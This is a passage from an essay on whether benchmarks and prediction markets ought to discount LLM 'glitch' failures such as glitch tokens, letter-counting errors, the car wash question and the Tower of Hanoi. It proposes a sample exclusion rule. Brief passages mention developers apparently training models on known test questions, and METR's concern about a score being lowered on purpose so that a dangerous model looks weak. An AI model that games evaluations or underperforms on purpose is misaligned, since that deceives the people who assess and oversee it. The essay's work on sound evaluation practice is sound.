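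Tokens explain only part of this. Fu and colleagues found that errors were much more closely related to the number of repeated letters in a word than to its number of tokens. A word's rarity made almost no difference, so these failures differ from those on under-trained tokens. Uzan and Pinter also found only a weak link between tokenization and counting errors. The link was stronger when models had to locate a letter within a word, because they did worse if the letter was inside a long token.

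Retokenization is a more direct test. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split words into single letters before giving them to Llama 3.1 8B. This raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, removing about a fifth of its errors. Tang and colleagues split the same model's glitch tokens into single characters or bytes, which repaired 48% of them.

However, separating the letters helps much more if the model also counts step by step. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's:

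| How the model received the string | Answering at once | Counting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Each letter in its own token | 50.7% | 96.8% |

The researchers separated the letters with quotation marks and commas, so they changed the text as well as the tokens. The results still suggest that this model couldn't reliably tell which letters were in a token, and that it couldn't count many items without writing down its progress.

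Some models seem to compute the right count internally and still give a wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) asked small open models how many times a letter occurred in a word, when the answer was always one, two or three. The models did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained to read the count from a model's internal signals was right more than 80% of the time at most stages of the calculation. The last stages then pushed the model towards a default answer, which for one Qwen model was "1". Tokenization had not hidden the letters from these models, although the finding may not apply to larger models or to those that reason before answering.

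### How newer models do

Newer models usually count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. Opper's *How many r are in strawberry* records that Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all gave the right answer. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" do so too.

Users soon found that ChatGPT still miscounted the r's in "cranberry", which also has three. One user got an answer of one, and TechRadar's reporter got two from GPT-5.5 (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s…'*, 2026). The reporter suspected that OpenAI had fixed only particular questions. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also reports signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, and gives examples from November 2025 of leading models failing on slight variations of it.

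These are single attempts, so they don't show how often the models fail. The errors persisted in June 2026, when *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, suggested that "Google" contains p's.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from eight open models, though its task was to give the length of a word rather than count one letter. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, scored 70%, 88% and 96%. When prompts included no worked examples, accuracy across the models tested without reasoning fell from 98% for English words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%.

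Longer words usually contain more tokens, so length alone could explain that fall. But Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces. Across all their tasks, they found 25 clear differences between English and random text, and random text was easier in 23. So tokenization still seems to matter in 2026, even if it isn't the whole cause.

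A chatbot with the right tool can avoid miscounting letters. Uzan and Pinter note that a very short program can count them exactly, and that telling a model to spell out the word first also helps. But a tool only helps if the chatbot uses it, so evaluators need to say whether they are testing the model alone or the whole product.

### The car wash question

The same announcement from ChatGPT's account said that ChatGPT could now solve the car wash problem, in which the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The catch is that the car has to be there. When TechRadar's reporter tried it, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok pointed out the catch. Grok also mentioned that the question was a popular test, so it may have learned the answer from discussions of the problem.

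This failure comes from the meaning of the question. Every word in it is common. The models that failed gave advice that would be sensible for an ordinary short trip, but they missed the purpose of this one. People sometimes miss this kind of catch too, judging by SimpleBench's human scores.

### A puzzle that people may also fail

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are simple, but *n* disks need at least $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

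In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero on this and three other puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. They tested each model 25 times at each size. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models also began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left. The team concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

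*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in reply that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out an answer. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant the reply as a joke and was surprised when people took it seriously, but some of its points are serious. One is that the largest versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the Apple team counted models as failing when they didn't solve them.

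Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for about 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early because the answer was so long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

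Another possibility is that small mistakes add up. *Lost in Context* (2026) gives the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different numbers of disks. The last column shows the accuracy expected if the model had the same chance of a mistake at every move, about 1 in 430, the rate that matches its result for eight disks.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
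| 6 | 63 | 96% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 74% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | less than 0.1% |

The match is rough, but it shows that a model can get more than 99% of moves right and still fail most large puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a more careful version of this idea on puzzles with randomly labelled disks, which a model can't solve from memory. It finds that a build-up of small random errors fits the collapse better than a failure of reasoning does.

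However, the models did no better when the Apple team gave them the method for solving the puzzle. One of the team's leaders told Marcus that this result, rather than the collapse alone, was the reason to doubt that the models were reasoning logically. But knowing the method would not help much if most failures came from slips in carrying out the moves.

It is also unclear how well people would do on the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus says in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, but concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. In O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down*, the writer knows the method and still expects to get lost in the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) describes a 1979 study of one person who needed several attempts to develop a good strategy for five disks.

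Marcus answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, so human mistakes don't excuse a machine's. This is a fair standard for a product. But the prediction market about Marcus requires questions that an average teenager could certainly answer, and a puzzle with 1,023 moves probably fails that condition, whether or not anyone calls it a glitch.

### Five tests for drawing the line

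An evaluator could use any of five tests to decide whether a failure is a glitch:

- **User test:** would a user plausibly send this input?
- **Person test:** if someone removed the feature that causes the failure, would a person still see the same question?
- **Rewording test:** does the model still fail when someone puts the request in other words?
- **Retokenization test:** does it still fail when it receives the same text in different tokens?
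- **Search test:** did someone find the input by searching for failures in this particular model?

The table applies them to the seven cases. Answers with "probably" are judgements based on the likely cause, not experimental results.

| Case | Would a user send it? | Same question to a person? | Survives rewording? | Survives retokenization? | Found by search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained token | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the string stays | Usually not | Usually |
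| Meaningless string | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Stray space in the template | Only a developer, by mistake | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Irrelevant sentence | Yes, or something like it | Yes | Not if the sentence goes | Probably | Yes, but on another model |
| Letters in "strawberry" | Yes | Yes | Often | Mostly | No |
| Car wash question | Mostly as a test | No | Probably | Probably | No |
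| Tower of Hanoi, ten disks | Rarely | No | Yes, if the model must list the moves | Probably | No |

Counting the letters in "strawberry" is the most useful example of the tests giving different results. Writing the letters separately doesn't change the question for a person but makes it easier for some models, so the failure counts as a problem of form under the person test. It counts as an ordinary mistake under the user and search tests. The retokenization test mostly gives the same result as those two, but that might change if the model could also count step by step.

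The test results for the stray space are split differently. Nobody searched for it, and it affected many different requests, so the search and rewording tests suggest an ordinary weakness. But users don't send it, and people would hardly notice it, which suggests a glitch.

Each test suits a different purpose. The user test is best for an average-case score, and it is close to Alexander's phrase "semi-normal". The person test identifies failures of form, which belong in a measure of robustness. The rewording test helps a benchmark's designers check whether bad phrasing caused a failure. The search test shows whether a collection of failures is evidence of how common they are, and it is closest to the market's phrase "hacking-like tricks".

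The retokenization test is the most useful for capability, as Tang and colleagues' repairs showed. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes one way to run it, which is to compare a model's answers when the same text is tokenized normally, split randomly, and split into single characters.

A second failure is harder to interpret, because an unusual split of the text into tokens can itself cause errors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance under random splits, but OLMo 2 7B kept only 73%. An evaluator therefore needs to check how much the new split harms the model on questions it normally gets right.

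### Can either side move the line?

Critics of exclusion worry that defenders of AI will call every new failure a glitch. Defenders could blame tokens for the "strawberry" failure, a trick question for the car wash failure, and the length of the answer for the Tower of Hanoi failure. Each excuse is partly true, but together they would leave very little that could count against a model. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) say in *SubTokenTest* that people often dismiss letter-counting failures as unimportant in practice, although tasks such as reading text-based maps and tables also depend on what is inside a token.

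Anyone who defends a model by blaming the form of an input should have to show that the form caused the failure. For most glitch tokens, they can show this by giving the model the same text in different tokens. For "strawberry", the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B supports only a small part of that explanation.

Supporters of exclusion have the opposite worry, that critics can call any trick normal because somebody has a real reason to type almost any string. For example, " davidjl" comes from a real username, and a strange product code is normal to the company that sells the product.

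One safeguard is to have other people judge which questions are normal, without telling them which ones the model failed and which it answered correctly. They would probably accept the "strawberry" question and reject a string of random symbols. Their judgement wouldn't show how often the model fails, so the critic would still have to report how many questions it took to find the failures.

Asking about "cranberry" is a fair check on whether ChatGPT has learned to count letters, because anyone who can count the r's in "strawberry" can count them in "cranberry" too. A defender might still complain that users changed the question as soon as ChatGPT could answer the old one. That complaint is stronger for one of the variations in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, which misspells "strawberry" with an extra r and adds a remark in brackets to confuse the model.

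## How should a benchmark or forecast state the exclusion?

An exclusion is best stated as a procedure that would lead two strangers to the same verdict. The rule on Alexander's prediction market falls well short of this because it gives one example of a banned trick and leaves all other cases to whoever decides the outcome.

### The dispute on Alexander's market

In the market's comments on Manifold, a trader asked Alexander what "bizarre hacking-like tricks" meant. The trader pointed out that people can easily give the last letter of the famous token's name, so excluding that question seemed artificial, and that traders couldn't predict what else Alexander would exclude. Alexander didn't clarify, and a trader opened a copy of the market without the exception.

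Another trader thought the exclusion was reasonable, arguing that token errors are "orthogonal" to a model's ability to reason because they come from how it converts text into embeddings, and that OpenAI has more urgent things to fix. The trader granted that Alexander might have explained his thinking.

The first trader's example shows that the rule is hard to apply. The trader wrote "solidGoldMagickarp", with a small "s" and an extra "c". A glitch token is an exact string, so a tokenizer would split this version into different tokens, and even an old GPT-3 model might have read it without trouble. Someone applying the rule would have to decide whether it bans only the token itself or also questions containing similar strings.

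The two sides were also talking about different things, the critic about how the question looks to a person and the defender about what caused the error. The rule is about the questioner's tricks and mentions neither.

Other parts of the rule also caused trouble. One trader cited a chatbot's habit of inventing pieces during a chess game as an egregious error, and another replied that they had done the same as a teenager playing blindfold. Someone else asked whether a chatbot would qualify if one of its components filtered out inputs likely to make the model fail. This matters for glitch tokens because a developer could use a list of replacements like the one Tang and colleagues built as such a component, and the product would then pass a test that the model alone would fail.

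### What the two prices could show

The original market stood at 43% in October 2025. The copy drops only the exception, so any three failures that satisfy the original also satisfy the copy. In theory, then, the copy's price should never be lower, and the gap between them has a simple meaning:

$$P(\text{copy}) - P(\text{original}) = P(\text{three failures, but only if tricks count}).$$

Suppose the copy stood at 60%, an invented figure. The 17-point gap would mean that traders saw a 17% chance of the exclusion deciding the outcome.

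The gap wouldn't measure how often users run into glitch tokens, because three strings are enough to settle the copy no matter how many people send them. It would also mix uncertainty about glitch tokens with uncertainty about what Alexander would call a trick. A trader who expects chatbots to go on miscounting letters, but worries that Alexander would call that a trick, would pay more for the copy without having any view about glitch tokens.

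A small gap between two markets might mean nothing. Manifold says on the page for another of its markets, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) cites a comparison in which Manifold did worse than other platforms on shared questions but was still calibrated, meaning events it prices at 40% happen about 40% of the time. Calibration is measured across many markets, so we can infer little from it about a difference of a few points between two of them.

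Market prices on similar questions are a poor substitute. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 50% chance that "pure" language models would still make stupid errors. That market covers a later date, and its wording doesn't include a teenager, a minimum failure rate or an exception for tricks.

### Precise rules can miss the point

Resolution criteria define what counts as the event happening. People argue about the outcome when the criteria are vague, but making them precise can change the question into one that nobody meant to ask.

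Alexander describes both problems in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction site that uses real money, bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He then wore a jacket that was arguably a suit, and the people voting on the outcome changed sides several times. Polymarket's market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela defined an invasion as a military offensive intended to establish control over part of the country. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket decided that this didn't meet the definition, which upset traders who had bet on an invasion. Alexander concludes that no rule can cover every case in advance.

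A forecaster writing an exclusion rule for glitches has the same choice. The rule could ban every string on a published list of glitch tokens, and anyone could apply it. But the list would be wrong for a model with a different tokenizer, and it would miss the unfinished message that confused Claude Opus 5. The phrase "bizarre tricks" covers new cases like that one, but people would have to argue about whether each one counts.

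Some forecasters have tried to be more exact. Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* depends on how often models make things up. According to a commenter, its creator promised to count only "regular (non-adversarial) use" and to require a hallucination rate around 1% of the original GPT-4's. This wording excludes glitch tokens that someone has searched for, but not those that appear in a pasted receipt.

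Manifold's *When will the top chatbot stop mentioning unimportant details from the prompt?* is even more precise. The chatbot passes if at least 8 of 10 replies leave out Sesame Street, showering, cereal and a watch. The creator considered this criterion clear enough to bet on the market. But a developer could pass by fixing the chatbot's replies to that one prompt, with no noticeable improvement for users elsewhere.

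The most elaborate attempt is Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*. It describes a hypothetical study in which an expert trains each person for an hour, then gives them five problems with 15 minutes for each. A task counts if at least half of the people solve three or more. A model gets the best prompt that anyone can write and also has to solve three of five. This test would exclude most glitches without a separate rule, because the prompt writer could usually find wording that avoids them.

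However, the creator didn't expect anyone to run the study, so relied instead on "the spirit of the tasks" and a set of examples. One trader also objected to the pass mark. Their company had tried using a language model to interpret date ranges, and it got at most about 80% right. That was enough to pass by the market's standard, but the company couldn't use the model because it needed at least 99%.

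### How professional evaluators handle it

People who test AI models for a living also have to decide which failures to discount. METR (2024), a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, published guidelines that sort failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
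| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may not suit others | The browsing tool can't read certain websites | Either fix it, or try to fix it on practice tasks and leave what remains |

Glitch tokens fit the first kind best if the developer has a replacement list for the whole vocabulary, since the same fix then works in almost any task. If an evaluator has to patch each string by hand, glitch tokens look more like a tradeoff. METR also treats a task as faulty if people can solve it using information that the model doesn't have. Asking for the last letter of " SolidGoldMagikarp" fits that description well.

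How far others can use METR's method depends on whether they share its purpose. METR wants to know what a model could do after moderate effort to improve it, because a thief or a determined user might make that effort. Someone choosing a chatbot for a help desk needs to know how the product works today, including its bugs. METR also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious. When it published the guidelines, METR called them informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

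Evaluators also remove faulty questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised fifteen existing datasets into what it calls platinum benchmarks. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) says the aim was to minimise wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, which hide how reliable a model is. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and nobody can tell from the score whether the missing 3% is the model's fault. Leading models still made simple mistakes on basic tasks in the revised datasets.

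The need to remove faulty questions from a benchmark is not a reason to remove glitch inputs. A question with a wrong answer key is unfair to everyone who takes the test, but "repeat this string" has one correct answer that every reader can see. A designer who deletes glitch questions while removing errors has made a separate decision and should say so.

Official guidance on these choices is new. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, which took comments until the end of March. Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right.

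The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to acknowledge any aspects they exclude. It recommends using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It also recommends running each question several times, since answers can vary even at temperature 0.

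A second NIST publication explains why the first of these steps matters. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, the agency distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Deleting ten glitch questions changes accuracy on the fixed set by a known amount, but accuracy on the wider population has no clear meaning until the evaluator says whether that population includes glitch inputs.

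Separate reporting is already normal for some kinds of weakness. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had separate sections for general capabilities, agent security and safeguards in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A report like that could easily include a section on glitch inputs.

### A sample rule

The rule below is for a forecast like Alexander's. It combines some of the tests for telling glitches from ordinary questions.

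1. Ask the named product the question 20 times, each time in a new conversation and with its normal settings. More than half of the answers must be wrong.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the answers reword the question in five ways, keeping any names or codes unchanged. Ask each version 20 times. More than half of these 100 answers must be wrong too.
3. Give the original question to 40 teenagers. At least 38 must answer correctly.
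4. Replace any suspicious string with another of the same kind, and ask 20 more times. If at least 18 answers are right, treat the string as the cause of the failure.
5. Mix the question with ordinary ones and show them to nine regular chatbot users, without saying how the chatbot did. Ask whether someone might send it for a reason other than testing the chatbot.
6. Exclude the failure if the string caused it and fewer than three of the nine say yes. Otherwise count it.

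The first three steps test whether there is a failure worth discussing, and the last three test whether it is a glitch. Step 1 isn't enough by itself, because a critic will submit only questions the chatbot has already answered wrongly. A chatbot that fails a question 40% of the time has a 13% chance of getting more than half of 20 answers wrong. If its failure rate is the same in every wording, adding step 2 cuts the chance that the question passes both steps by luck to about 0.2%.

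Step 4 uses a replacement string because testers can't normally choose how a commercial chatbot splits text into tokens. With an open model, they could use the retokenization test instead, which gives better evidence. A replacement is least reliable when the question is about a named thing, since the chatbot may have been trained on more text about the new name.

Three invented failures illustrate how the rule would apply. In the first, the chatbot fails to repeat "qvForumReplyBot", a leftover vocabulary entry, when the critic asks it to. In the second, a customer asks it to copy a lamp's name from a receipt into a return form, and it writes a different lamp's name. In the third, someone baking three loaves together, each needing 40 minutes, asks how long the oven must be on, and the chatbot answers two hours.

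| Result | Leftover string | Lamp | Oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, original wording | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong answers, rewordings | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Teenagers who answer correctly | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Wrong answers after a replacement | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Users who say someone might send it | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
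| Verdict | Excluded | Counted | Counted |

The oven question has no suspicious string, so the testers replaced "loaves" with "pies", and the chatbot still failed. The lamp is more difficult because its name is a glitch token, so the trader who called token errors "orthogonal" would presumably exclude it. Under the sample rule it counts, because customers have an ordinary reason to send it. A forecaster who cares only about reasoning could delete step 5 and exclude every failure that a string caused. Either choice is defensible, but traders need to know which applies before they buy.

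### The same results reported in three ways

How the three failures would settle the forecast depends on how the forecaster treats glitches. A benchmark score would depend on the same choice. Suppose a benchmark has 180 everyday questions, of which the chatbot gets 162 right, and 20 questions with leftover strings, of which it gets 10 right.

| Treatment of glitch inputs | Forecast that needs three failures | Benchmark score |
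|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Two failures, so the critic falls short | 90% |
| Counted | Three failures, so the critic succeeds | 86% |
| Reported separately | Two everyday failures and one glitch failure | 90% on everyday questions, 50% on leftover strings |

The 86% depends heavily on how many strings the designer chose to include. If there were 100 instead of 20 and the two separate scores stayed at 90% and 50%, the combined score would be 76%.

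A forecast question still has to resolve yes or no, so separate reporting means asking two questions, one with the exclusion and one without. The trader who copied Alexander's market did this. In the invented case, the original would resolve against Marcus and the copy in his favour.

A benchmark designer also has to exclude questions regardless of whether the chatbot answered them correctly. If the designer deleted only the ten failures on leftover strings and kept the ten successes, the score would be 172 out of 190, or 90.5%. The difference is small here, but a rule that removes only failures can never lower a score. The designer can avoid this by having the panel sort all the questions before testing begins.

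### Safeguards against abuse

Evaluators should set the exclusion rule before testing begins. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. This stops a developer from inventing a reason to exclude an embarrassing failure after finding it, or a critic from widening the meaning of "normal" after finding a string that works. The rule should set out a procedure for exclusion rather than a list of known glitches, since any such list will soon be out of date.

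Evaluators should also publish every item they exclude, with the model's answers and the reason for excluding it. METR asks for a written explanation of each failed run, so that an outsider can read the records and check how the evaluators classified it. Developers, governments and independent researchers have different interests, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out, and this is partly why practice varies.

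If the excluded questions are published, developers can train on them and attackers can use the glitch strings. An evaluator who plans to reuse the questions could publish the number of exclusions and their effect on the score immediately, then release the questions when the test is retired.

Readers should check whether the exclusions raised or lowered the score and who benefits from the change. METR worries about developers who want a dangerous model to look weak, so it warns that a much lower score after removing or repeating runs is a sign of gaming. A company advertising its chatbot has the opposite motive, so a higher score after exclusions is the suspicious result.

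Finally, someone without a stake should apply the rule. On Manifold the person who creates a market normally decides its outcome, so Alexander would judge a question on which he has published a forecast. The creator of the market on Marcus's 2029 predictions promised not to bet on it because its criteria were loose, and was wary of letting people score their own predictions.

Putting the decision to a vote doesn't remove the problem if the voters have money at stake. Alexander describes a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on "yes" called for a decision when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. The market resolved to "yes", although the apparent agreement had already collapsed. The nine people in the sample rule should therefore hold no shares in the market and have no ties to the critic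 or the company that made the chatbot.
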